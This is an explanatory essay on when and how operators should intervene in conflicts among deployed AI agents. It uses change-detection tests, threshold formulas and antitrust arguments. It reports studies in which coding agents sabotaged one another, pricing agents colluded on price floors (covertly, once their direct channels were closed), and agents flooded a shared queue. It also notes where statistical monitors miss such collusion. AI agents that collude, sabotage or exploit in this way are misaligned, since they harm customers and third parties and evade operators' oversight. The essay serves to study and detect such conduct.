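# When operators should intervene in conflicts among the AI agents they deploy

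## Operators, agents and the conflicts between them

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies now run many agents side by side in software projects, markets and games, where the agents' goals can clash. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment with three coding agents on a shared server. Each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Nobody had told the agents about one another, and they soon began sabotaging one another's work.

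The people who set up that server could read what the agents wrote and switch any of them off. They were the operator, which here means the person or organisation that deploys agents, or runs the market, game or platform they act in, and can change or stop them. Agents are valuable because they work unsupervised, so an operator who intervenes in every conflict loses much of that value. But if the operator never intervenes, a conflict will eventually harm the operator or someone else.

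### Three kinds of operator

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), divides the people behind an agent into the model developer, who trains the underlying model, the system deployer, who builds and runs the larger system around it, and the user, who sets its goal. That division helps determine who should have prevented one agent's mistake, but when several agents clash, how many of them the operator controls matters more. An operator may own all the agents, host a platform where other people's agents interact, or be a developer running a test.

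*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for running a group of agents instead of one: parts of the job may have to happen separately and at the same time, the whole may be too complex for one agent, and the others can carry on if one fails. The owner of such a group gives every agent its task and can read every instruction and log. It can usually also read the reasoning that the models write out as they work, though Shavit and colleagues warn that models do not always rely on that reasoning. It can change an agent's instructions, revoke a password or stop any agent. Because the owner bears most of the loss when its own agents fight, it has a good reason to stop them without being told to.

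A host is in a weaker position. It sees what passes through its system, such as listings, bids, messages and payments, but normally can't see a seller's instructions to its agent or the agent's memory, and it can't rewrite either. It does control which agents may enter and the rules they must follow there. Amazon has told its sellers that AI agents must identify themselves as automated, comply with a new Agent Policy and stop access on request. These terms are part of a March 2026 update to the seller contract, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. eBay's terms go further and, from February 20, 2026, forbid "buy-for-me agents" and other automated buyers that lack its permission, as PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* reported.

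A host is not always neutral, either. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model sellers, describes a result by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers, each learning separately, arrived at complementary strategies that exploited biases in AI shopping agents. This harmed consumers even though the platform and sellers had made no agreement. Such a platform would be a poor judge of when to intervene.

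A developer running a test sees and controls the most. It can rewind a run to an earlier moment, change one thing and run it again, and no real customer loses money if the agents misbehave. Much of the evidence about colluding and fighting agents comes from such tests. An owner could copy much of what the testers did, but a host mostly could not, so a remedy that works in the laboratory may be unavailable to a host.

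### Collusion, exploitation and escalation

Collusion happens when agents that should act independently coordinate for their own gain at the expense of others. Anthropic gave three to eight agents a private channel in a pricing game where each aimed to maximise its own profit. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Exploitation means one agent gains by deceiving, coercing or outmatching another agent or the person it acts for. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, and the company ran the market four times with different mixtures of models. The same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, did the selling, and for $38 when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. As the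 operator, Anthropic hosted the market and supplied every agent, so it could compare the two sales, which no single seller could do.

In an escalation, each side answers the other with a stronger measure, so the damage grows. Hammond and colleagues describe this among agents that share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. One agent starts taking too much, the others respond by taking more, and the resource collapses sooner.

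Hammond and colleagues apply the word "conflict" to agents whose goals partly diverge, and count an outcome as conflict if it could be better for one agent without being worse for another. The fishing agents meet that definition, but colluding sellers may not. If only the sellers' interests count, ordinary competition fits the definition better, because both sellers would earn more by raising their prices together. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat collusion separately, as cooperation in settings that ought to be competitive.

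Collusion between selling agents looks peaceful but harms their customers. The agents don't lock each other out or report grievances, and prices hold steady. The real conflict is between the sellers and their customers, who appear in the agents' logs only as sales figures. The customers' loss is third-party harm, meaning damage to people who are neither the operator nor the owners of the agents in conflict. A price war looks alarming on a chart but benefits customers, so an operator who judges by how much the agents are fighting will get both cases wrong.

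### The two-seller pricing game

Most experiments on collusion use some version of a game that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) set up for simple learning programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) later had language models play it in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two sellers offer similar products, each with a unit cost of 1. In every period, both set a price at the same time, then see both prices and their own sales and profit. The language models play 300 periods. They are told to maximise long-run profit but are not told to collude. They do not know the demand formula and cannot send each other messages.

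With 100 potential customers per period, seller 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices, and its profit is $(p_1 - 1) \cdot q_1$. The 2 stands for the quality of the products. The 0.25 sets how different customers find them, and a smaller number would make buyers quicker to switch to the cheaper seller. The 1 at the end of the denominator stands for the choice to buy nothing.

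Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of both sellers would set to maximise their joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives them as 1.473 and 1.925. With these prices, the formula yields the following results for a single period.

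| Prices (seller 1 / seller 2) | Units sold | Profit | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive: 1.47 / 1.47 | 47.1 / 47.1 | 22.3 / 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Both monopoly: 1.93 / 1.93 | 36.5 / 36.5 | 33.7 / 33.7 | 27.0 |
| Seller 1 undercuts: 1.66 / 1.93 | 62.2 / 21.7 | 41.2 / 20.1 | 16.1 |

Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit by about half. Customers who still buy pay 31 percent more, and about 23 percent of the customers who would have bought at the competitive price go without.

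### How fear of retaliation holds prices up

The bottom row of the table shows why high prices should be hard to sustain. A seller that drops from the monopoly price to 1.66 earns 41 instead of 34, at its rival's expense. If the game ended there, cutting the price would always be more profitable.

But the game continues, so the rival can retaliate. Suppose it drops to the competitive price and the first seller has to follow. Each then earns 22 per period instead of 34. The original cut brought in a one-time gain of between 7 and 8, and each period of competitive pricing costs the first seller more than 11, so a single period of retaliation wipes out the gain. A seller that expects this response does better to keep its price unchanged. Economists call the result tacit collusion. It can arise without promises or messages, as long as each seller can observe the other's price, remember it and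 give weight to later profits. Anthropic found that its sellers kept matching prices to the penny through a public listings board after it removed their direct channels.

Calvano and colleagues showed the mechanism at work in programs that learn by trial and error which price is most profitable after each combination of earlier prices. Across the settings they tried, these programs earned on average 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. The researchers then took control of one program for a single period and made it cut its price. Where both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54. In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods and the old prices returned. The forced cut reduced the cutter's profits by 3 to 4 percent, with later profits discounted somewhat. When the researchers gave the programs no memory,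 so that neither could punish the other for a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

Because language models write down their plans, Fish and colleagues could test the same idea through text. They rewound their runs to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its next price, which was substantially higher. Text that warns of retaliation leads the agent to keep its price up. "Fear" is shorthand for this effect, which does not depend on a model feeling anything.

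A program may also overcharge because it has learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. Firms would soon drop a program that loses them money by mistake, but they have no such reason to drop one that earns them more than competition would. Profitable overcharging can therefore last until someone outside the arrangement stops it.

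### What an operator can do

An intervention is any act by the operator that changes what the agents can do, know, remember or gain. From mildest to strongest, the options run roughly like this:

1. Watch. The operator reads the logs, or sets a second AI system to review the agents' actions, as Shavit and colleagues suggest. This changes nothing for the agents, so strictly speaking it comes before intervention.
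2. Warn the agents or their owners that some conduct is out of bounds. Garra put a warning of this kind into the sellers' instructions.
3. Change the payoffs or the rules. Garra also tried deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits and, separately, adding another seller to the market.
4. Restrict communication, for instance by closing private channels.
5. Wipe memory. An agent with no record of a price cut cannot punish it.
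6. Replace an agent with a different model, or with a fresh copy under new instructions.
7. Pause. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents "time out" at intervals until a person has reviewed and reauthorised them.
8. Shut down. This can leave a mess: an agent that stops after sending two of five meeting invitations leaves two people expecting a meeting. Shavit and colleagues would have agents prepare a fallback beforehand, such as a script that tells the two.
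9. Reverse the results, by cancelling sales, refunding customers or restoring files.

The order is not strict, since wiping the memory of an agent that has worked on something for a month may well be more disruptive than pausing it for an hour. An operator's role also limits its options. A host cannot wipe or replace an agent that belongs to someone else, so suspension may be almost the only option left once warnings and new rules have failed.

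The intervention threshold is the probability of harm, or the measured level of a warning sign, at which the operator intervenes. With a low threshold, the operator sometimes intervenes against harmless conduct (a false alarm), and with a high one, the operator leaves some harmful conduct alone (missed harm).

There are five positions on when operators should intervene in conflicts among their agents, and how. The first is that operators should let the agents settle their own conflicts unless outsiders suffer. The second is that operators should wait for a complaint and then respond in steps, starting with the mildest that might work. The third, a more economic view, is that operators should preferably keep the agents running and change the rules and payoffs until the agents no longer gain from harmful conduct. The fourth, held by people who doubt that anyone can judge these cases fast enough,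 is that agents should halt automatically at limits the operator has set in advance. The fifth is that operators will act too late as long as the choice is theirs, so the law should require them to act.

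## How to calculate a threshold for intervening

Suppose two selling agents on a company's marketplace have charged the same high price for a week. The operator can't tell whether they are colluding or whether both sellers' costs have gone up. Whichever of the five positions it favours, it has to weigh the cost of acting now against a harm that may not be coming. Five quantities matter:

- $p$, the probability that the conduct is harmful
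- $H$, the harm still to come if the conduct is harmful and nobody intervenes
- $e$, the share of that harm that the intervention would prevent
- $F$, the cost of disturbing conduct that turns out to be harmless, such as lost sales
- $K$, the fixed cost of acting, such as staff time, which the operator pays either way

### The basic rule

If the operator leaves the agents alone, the expected cost is $pH$. If it intervenes, it pays $K$ for certain. With probability $p$ the conduct was harmful, and the part of the harm that the intervention fails to prevent, $(1-e)H$, still happens. With probability $1-p$ the conduct was harmless and the operator has wasted $F$. So intervening is cheaper when

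$$pH > p(1-e)H + (1-p)F + K.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ on one side gives the intervention threshold:

$$p > \frac{F + K}{eH + F}.$$

If the harm is \$10,000, the disturbance cost is \$1,500 and the fixed cost is \$500, an effective measure that prevents 80 percent of the harm has a threshold of 2,000 / 9,500, or about 0.21. A weak measure that prevents 20 percent has a threshold of 2,000 / 3,500, or about 0.57. An operator who thinks collusion is 40 percent likely should use the effective measure, which lowers the expected cost from \$4,000 to \$2,200. The weak measure would raise it to \$4,600, so if it is the only one available, the operator should leave the agents alone. A measure that prevents less than 5 percent of the harm isn't worth using even when the operator is certain of collusion, because it saves less than the \$500 fixed cost.

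Doctors have had this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's result that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting $eH - K$ for the doctor's benefit and $F + K$ for the doctor's harm gives the operator's formula.

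The medical version also points to two mistakes an operator could easily make. The first is to count the disturbance, $F$, only when the conduct is harmless, as the formula above does. A treatment's side effects hit sick patients too. Similarly, an agent that colludes on one product may be doing honest work on fifty others, and pausing it loses that work whether or not it was colluding. When $F$ applies in both cases, the threshold is $(F + K)/(eH)$, which is 0.25 for the effective measure and 1 for the weak one, so the weak one is never worth using.

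The second mistake is counting the same harm twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails when the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent also defines the disease. An operator who defines collusion as "customers are overpaying" and then measures $H$ by how much they overpay has the same problem. The operator should instead treat the overpayment as certain and ask whether it is large enough to act on. If the disturbance costs \$1,500 in any case, the effective measure is worth using once the expected loss exceeds 2,000 / 0.8, or \$2,500.

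The model has had limited use in clinics, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those doctors use. Operators should expect similar gaps, and a threshold that looks absurd is a good reason to recheck the five inputs.

### What waiting is worth

So far we have considered only two choices for the operator, intervening now or never. The operator can also keep watching, which lets any harm continue but may show whether there is anything to stop.

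Suppose $p$ is 0.3. Using the effective measure now has an expected cost of \$2,150, and never acting has an expected cost of \$3,000. Suppose also that the harm builds up evenly over 50 periods, at \$200 per period, and that watching for five more periods would show for certain whether the agents are colluding. If they are, the operator loses \$1,000 while it watches, pays \$500 to act and still loses a fifth of the remaining \$9,000, for a total of \$3,300. If they aren't, it loses nothing. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 3,300, or \$990, which is less than half the expected cost of acting at once. Evidence is rarely that conclusive, but in this example waiting for it would have a lower expected cost than acting at once even if it took 29 periods.

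The option to wait can raise the threshold probability for acting immediately but cannot lower it, because acting now must then also be better than waiting. So 0.21 is a minimum. The threshold also rises as a conflict continues, because there is less harm left to prevent. If \$5,000 of harm remains instead of \$10,000, the threshold is 0.36.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the classic rule for when to stop watching and choose between two explanations, here "competing" and "colluding". For each new observation, the operator calculates how many times more likely it is under collusion than under competition, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running sum. If the sum reaches an upper limit, the operator concludes that the agents are colluding. If it reaches a lower limit, the operator concludes that they are competing. Otherwise, the operator keeps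 watching. Limits of about +2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to evidence of 19 to 1 in either direction, hold the chance of each kind of error to about 5 percent.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that statisticians value this test because, when the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average, whichever explanation is true. It also describes a version that assigns a loss to each observation and each mistake. The limits move closer together as the loss per observation rises, and further apart as the loss per mistake rises. For an operator, the loss from each observation is mainly the harm that continues while it watches, so faster harm justifies deciding on less evidence.

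### A running test for a change in prices

Wald's test assumes that the agents have been either colluding or competing from the start. But agents may compete for 200 periods and only then begin to collude, by which time the test would have ended with the conclusion that they were competing. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects changes that begin at an unknown time. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives its steps and guarantees.

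In the two-seller pricing game, the competitive price is 1.473. Suppose that a seller's price varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), and that collusion would raise the average to 1.70. That is slightly below the 1.73 that Garra's sellers averaged under the instructions that produced the higher prices. The operator then proceeds as follows:

1. Give each new price $x$ a score, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier that price is under collusion than under competition. For normally distributed prices the score is

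$$s = \frac{1.70 - 1.473}{0.15^2}\left(x - \frac{1.473 + 1.70}{2}\right) \approx 10.09\,(x - 1.5865).$$

2. Add the score to a running total that starts at zero.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Intervene, or at least investigate, when the total reaches a chosen alarm level.

Prices above the midpoint of 1.5865 raise the total, and prices below it lower the total. While the sellers compete, the average score is about −1.15 per period, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once they collude, the total rises by about 1.15 per period. Without the reset to zero, 200 periods of honest pricing would leave the total about 230 points below zero, and colluding sellers could overcharge for about another 200 periods before it recovered.

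Here is how the total moves for nine made-up prices, with collusion beginning in period 4. The last column is explained below.

| Period | Price | Score | Running total | Probability that collusion has begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.38 | −2.08 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.61 | +0.24 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 1.74 | +1.55 | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.58 | −0.07 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
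| 6 | 1.80 | +2.15 | 3.87 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 1.72 | +1.35 | 5.22 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1.66 | +0.74 | 5.96 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 1.78 | +1.95 | 7.91 | 0.99 |

The alarm goes off in period 7, the fourth period of collusion, if the alarm level is 5, and in period 9 if it is 7. The average delay is roughly the alarm level divided by the gain per period, or 4 to 5 periods for a level of 5 and about 6 for a level of 7. This estimate ignores how far the total overshoots the alarm level.

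A test that detects changes sooner also raises more false alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the usual measure of false alarms, the average run length to false alarm, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. For the cumulative-sum test it is at least $e^b$, where $b$ is the alarm level and $e$ here is the mathematical constant 2.718. False alarms are therefore at least 148 periods apart on average with a level of 5, and at least 1,097 with a level of 7. If the agents set prices every hour, these are about 6 days and 46 days.

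This trade-off favors the operator, because about two extra periods of delay make the guaranteed gap between false alarms more than seven times as long. It also makes the test practical for a host with many markets. Watching 1,000 markets instead of one multiplies the false alarms by 1,000, but raising the alarm level by 6.9 offsets that increase and adds only about six periods of delay in each market.

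The running total is not a probability, so the operator can't compare it directly with a threshold of 0.21. Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe a rule by the mathematician A. N. Shiryaev that uses a probability. The operator first estimates the chance that collusion begins in any given period. After each price, it updates the probability that collusion has already begun, and it raises the alarm when that probability passes a fixed level. The last column of the table shows this probability for a 1 percent chance per period. After period 6 it is 0.54, which is above the threshold for the effective measure (0.21) but just below the threshold for the weak one (0.57). An operator with the weak measure has to wait for the next price. With either measure, the operator might intervene later still if further waiting is valuable enough.

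Close inspection costs money too, especially if a person has to read the agents' logs. A variant of Shiryaev's rule adds a second, lower threshold, and the operator takes observations only while the probability is above it. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's examples with normally distributed observations, this variant cut the cost of observation by more than half and kept the delay within 10 percent of the original rule's.

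### Why learning agents break the test

These figures hold only if each price is independent of the one before, prices follow a normal distribution, and the operator knows the spread of prices and their average before and after the change. AI sellers mostly don't meet these conditions, though a textbook factory process might.

The test's least accurate assumption is that prices are independent over time. Garra measured how strongly each seller's price depended on its own previous price and found a coefficient of 0.919 under one set of instructions and 0.829 under the other, where 0 would mean no dependence. With a coefficient of 0.919, a price that is high by chance is still about half as far above the average eight periods later. The test treats each of those eight prices as separate evidence of collusion, so false alarms can come far more often than once every 148 periods. In a long series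 with that much dependence, about 24 prices carry as much information about the average as one independent price.

*Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which quality-control charts built for independent data gave "seriously misleading conclusions" on dependent data. The usual remedy is to predict each price from the last one and test only the prediction errors. These errors are independent if collusion changes the average price but not how each price depends on the last.

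This remedy also delays the alarm considerably. If prices have the same spread as before, but each depends on the previous one with a coefficient of 0.919 and they drift towards 1.70 instead of jumping there, each prediction error reflects only a small part of the change. The gain per period falls from 1.15 to about 0.05, so an alarm level of 5 takes roughly 100 periods to reach, a third of the 300-period game. The remedy may not even apply, because when sellers start to match each other's prices, the dependence between successive prices probably changes as well as the average.

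Learning agents also keep changing their behavior. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that real data often keep shifting after a change, whereas classical theory assumes they settle into one new pattern. With AI sellers, the shifting starts before the change. Garra's sellers often took about 150 periods to settle on stable prices, so an operator watching from the first period would see averages move for reasons unrelated to collusion.

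Agents may also raise prices less than the operator expects. If they raise the average only to 1.58, just below the midpoint, the total has no upward trend and the test may take a very long time to catch them. The operator can estimate the new average as prices come in, but small rises are still slow to detect, and with independent prices, a rise half as large takes about four times as long to catch. When the agents choose to start colluding is less of a concern. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Page's test gives the shortest possible worst-case delay even against an adversary who sees every price and picks the worst moment to start, provided the other assumptions hold.

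I would still use the test, but an operator shouldn't set its alarm level from the formula. It is safer to run the agents in a setting where they are known to compete, count how often each level gives a false alarm, and use those counts to choose a level.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In the formula, $H$ should include only the loss that would remain after any later repair, plus the cost of the repair. A seller can refund customers it has overcharged, for example, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a customer's files can't restore them. If refunds would recover 70 percent of a \$10,000 harm at no cost, $H$ is \$3,000 and the effective measure's threshold is 0.51. If nothing is recoverable, the threshold is 0.21.

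Irreversible harm also tends to be larger. For a harm of \$100,000, the threshold drops to about 0.02, so the operator should act even on a suspicion that is probably wrong. Doctors reason the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, because the treatment does so much damage.

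Irreversible harm also often comes all at once, which removes the value of waiting. In the earlier example, watching for five periods cost at most \$1,000 because the harm built up slowly. If the whole \$10,000 loss falls in period 3, the operator learns the answer in period 5, too late to prevent the loss.

Interventions also differ in how easily the operator can undo them. Suppose a one-day pause prevents 10 percent of the harm and costs \$150 if the agents were innocent, plus a fixed cost of \$50. Its threshold is 200 / 1,150, or about 0.17. A shutdown prevents 95 percent of the harm, but it costs \$5,000 if the agents were innocent, because their unfinished work is lost, plus a fixed cost of \$500. Its threshold is 5,500 / 14,500, or about 0.38. The pause is the better of the two up to a probability of about 0.40, and the shutdown is better above that.

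This comparison underestimates the value of a pause because it leaves out what the operator may learn during that day. Watching and pausing both give the operator time to investigate, but watching lets the harm continue. A pause stops the harm, but it also stops new prices and messages, so the operator has to learn from the existing logs or by questioning the agents' owners. If no one is available to do that, the operator will know no more at the end of the pause than at the start. A pause can also do permanent damage when the agents are working to a deadline, and its $F$ may then be close to that of a shutdown.

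### What the five positions disagree about

All five positions are compatible with the formula. They differ over the numbers that go into it.

People who would let agents settle their own conflicts expect little further harm (a low $H$), because they think the agents will soon stop on their own, and they consider interruptions very disruptive (a high $F$). In the example with the effective measure, halving $H$ raises the threshold from 0.21 to 0.36, and doubling $F$ raises it to 0.32. Those who would wait for complaints treat a complaint as evidence that raises $p$, and they begin with mild measures to keep $F$ low. The case for changing rules and payoffs depends on a high $e$ and on a low $F$, which is low because the agents keep working. Halving $e$ would weaken that case as much as halving $H$, because the formula uses only their product.

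Supporters of automatic halts doubt that anyone can estimate $p$ before the damage is done, so they would set the limits beforehand. Supporters of a legal duty distrust the operator's estimate of $H$, especially when the operator profits from the collusion. An operator that counts only a fifth of its customers' \$10,000 loss gets a threshold of 0.65 for the effective measure, so it would leave the agents alone at a probability of 0.5 without making any arithmetic error.

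Evidence can narrow these disagreements. Operators can trust their estimate of $p$ only as far as they can recognise harmful conduct. Evidence on whether agents settle conflicts themselves helps operators estimate $H$, and they can estimate $e$, $F$ and $K$ from trials of particular interventions.

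## The case for standing back unless outsiders are harmed

Markets and games exist so that rivals can compete, so somebody has to lose. A seller that loses customers to a cheaper rival has not been wronged, even if its agent complains. Supporters of standing back think an operator that steps in whenever one agent beats another destroys the competition its users came for. They want operators to intervene only when a conflict harms third parties or an agent breaks the system's rules, for example by using a stolen password.

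Customers are third parties, so this position doesn't excuse collusion. Its supporters argue that an operator who only suspects collusion should usually wait, because intervening by mistake does more harm than waiting too long.

### Mistaken bans and mistaken tolerance

The classic version of this argument is about courts. *The Limits of Antitrust* (Easterbrook, 1984) compares the two mistakes a judge can make about a business practice. If the judge bans a useful practice, every other firm has to avoid it too, and its benefits may be lost for good. If the judge permits a harmful one, the resulting high prices attract new competitors, who eventually bring prices down, though Easterbrook admitted that this could take a long time.

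He also thought that most cooperation between firms is useful, so a practice that puzzles the judge is probably harmless. Suppose 5 percent of arrangements of some kind are harmful and courts judge 10 percent of cases wrongly. Out of 1,000 arrangements, they would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 useful ones, or about two useful arrangements for every harmful one.

In terms of the threshold formula, Easterbrook claims that $H$, the harm still to come, shrinks without intervention. In the earlier example, collusion costs customers \$200 per period for 50 periods. If new competitors reduce that loss by 10 percent each period, the total falls from \$10,000 to about \$2,000, and the threshold for the effective measure rises from 0.21 to 0.65. An operator who thinks collusion is 40 percent likely should then leave the agents alone.

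Another of his reasons applies less well to operators. He argued that a practice that cuts costs saves money on every unit, while a monopoly causes a loss only where output falls. He therefore treats the higher price that remaining customers pay as a transfer to the sellers rather than a loss, but an operator whose test is third-party harm has to count it as harm.

Easterbrook would still hold price-fixing unlawful when firms with market power agree on prices without combining any of their production, because cartels "reduce output and produce nothing in return". Market power is the ability to raise prices significantly without losing so many sales that the increase is unprofitable. So his argument wouldn't protect sellers with market power whose agents agree on price floors in a private channel. It applies better to two agents that charge the same high price but have never communicated.

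A marketplace operator can also drop a ban overnight, whereas the Supreme Court may take decades to abandon a rule. Finding out that a ban was a mistake is harder, because agents that obey it produce no evidence about what it prevents. An operator could get that evidence by lifting the ban in a few markets and comparing them with the rest.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, rejects the main assumptions behind this approach. He argues that antitrust conservatives are wrong to believe that entry corrects markets, that cartels are unstable and that mistaken precedents outlast market power. Even a sympathetic article in Regulation (2020), a Cato Institute magazine, concedes that Easterbrook's view of the relative harms of too much and too little enforcement needs some adjustment.

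### Whether new sellers bring prices down

The pricing game shows how entry is supposed to work. Suppose two sellers are holding the monopoly price when a third arrives with the same costs and quality. The formula for sales, with a third seller added, gives these profits per period:

| What the newcomer does | Newcomer's profit | Profit of each original seller |
|---|---|---|
| Undercuts at 1.59 while the others stay at 1.93 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
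| Matches the others at 1.93 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| All three end up competing, at 1.37 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

If the newcomer undercuts, the original sellers each earn less than the 22.3 they would have earned by competing from the start, which is the correction Easterbrook expected. But undercutting earns the newcomer only 9.7 more than matching, and if the others retaliate until all three compete, it loses 12.7 in each later period. A newcomer that looks ahead therefore has the same reason to keep its price up as the original sellers. If it runs the same model under similar instructions, it may well keep its price up too.

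New sellers can also enter the market too slowly to protect customers. If a new seller needs a week to set up and the agents change their prices every hour, customers overpay for 168 pricing periods before anyone can undercut the agents.

In many systems, nobody can enter without the operator's consent. The owner of a team of agents picks every member, and eBay admits automated buyers only with its permission. Easterbrook's case for patience is weak in such systems because competitors can't enter in response to high prices. The harm doesn't shrink until the operator acts, and even admitting another seller is an intervention. His argument works best in an open marketplace with many independent sellers, where a suspected pair has little power over prices.

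### Why cartels break down

Even without newcomers, a cartel's members have a reason to cheat. *Easterbrook on Errors* (McChesney, 2010) describes cartels as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each member does better by cutting its price whatever the others do. Easterbrook cites one study suggesting that collusion becomes impossible or very unstable once an industry has three substantial rivals, and another suggesting that five owners of a shared oil field were too many for a stable agreement without government help. Some AI agents have also broken their truces in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending-machine businesses.

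The prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of sellers that meet again every hour, though. Their incentive to cheat depends on how long cheating can go unnoticed. A human cartel member might offer secret discounts for months. In the two-seller game, a seller that escaped notice for 10 periods would gain about 75, and its rival would need 7 periods of retaliation to cancel that gain. But agents that read each other's public prices can respond after one period, when the gain is only 7.5. If the retaliation is permanent, cheating is profitable only for a seller that values the next period's profit at less than about 40 percent of the current one's. Few businesses value profit an hour from now so little, so the agents' speed makes this kind of cartel more stable.

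Cheating also requires one seller to cut its price while the others hold theirs, and copies of one model may be too alike for that to happen. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. If sellers did this, customers would get a sudden price cut. But copies that think alike could just as easily all keep the price high. Anthropic's sellers colluded in groups of three to eight, a range in which Easterbrook's studies suggest a cartel would struggle.

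An operator should therefore hesitate to count on cheating when its sellers share a model and can see one another's prices. It has more reason to do so when prices are private and the agents come from different developers. (Some researchers doubt that pricing agents collude on their own at all, in which case there is less to worry about either way.)

### What owners know and the operator doesn't

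Suppose two agents request the same hour on a shared server. One owner has a deadline tonight and the other could wait until Friday, but the operator sees only two identical requests. If the operator decides by order of arrival, it may well give the hour to the agent whose owner could wait. The agents have their owners' deadlines, so the one with the earlier deadline could pay the other to wait, and both owners would be better off.

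The case for standing back is a small-scale version of an old argument from economics. Friedrich Hayek held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among the people it plans for. Ronald Coase added that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and its neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce the result. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make it cheap. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that sets a price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery company's agent pays that price or takes another route, so nobody has to decide whether to ban trucks.

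*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, similarly treats agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact directly, and predicts that they will dramatically cut the cost of these activities. Obadia (2026), in a thesis for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, also imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate and check agreements for their owners.

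Krier acknowledges that bargaining has preconditions. Somebody has to decide who starts with which right, such as whether the family has a right to clean air or the trucks a right to the road, and that decision affects who ends up richer. Courts have to enforce the deals. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. Inside a company's system, the operator has to do much of this work before it can stand back. It has to assign the server hours, hold payments until both sides deliver, and prohibit some conduct.

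Without that work, agents can flood a system with requests, as Anthropic found when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they ran programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was pursuing its own jobs sensibly enough, and none had broken a rule. A person watching the queue would have had little time to decide whether this was healthy rivalry.

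Bargaining also protects owners only if they can tell a bad deal from a good one. Krier expects people to identify and abandon agents that serve them poorly if switching is easy. But the participants in Anthropic's Project Deal hardly noticed when a weaker model got them worse deals, and owners who don't notice see no reason to switch, however easy it is.

### How EVE Online draws the line

For two decades, CCP Games has followed something close to this policy in EVE Online, a game in which players trade, form companies and fight wars in a shared galaxy. Heise online's *Eve Online* reported in 2026 that the Icelandic developer is now called Fenris Creations and that Google DeepMind plans to test AI models in the game.

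CCP's *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* confirms that the game permits scams, confidence tricks and theft. Kotaku quoted a support note saying that when a player loses money this way, "there is nothing the Support Team can do for the victim". CCP's *Reimbursement Policy updated* defends this restraint as fair, explaining that the company has to treat similar cases alike and that "often this is best done by not interfering at all".

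Much of what CCP punishes involves harm outside the game. A player who uses a charity as a front for a scam may lose the account permanently. The company also bans selling game currency for real money, and its *Team Security* (2022) traces that currency to credit card fraud, hacked accounts and farms of automated players. Other offences break the game's own rules. Running a bot brings a three-day ban the first time and a permanent one the second. Players may lie to their victims about almost anything, but CCP's *Terms of Service History and Clarification* bars them from pretending to be another player.

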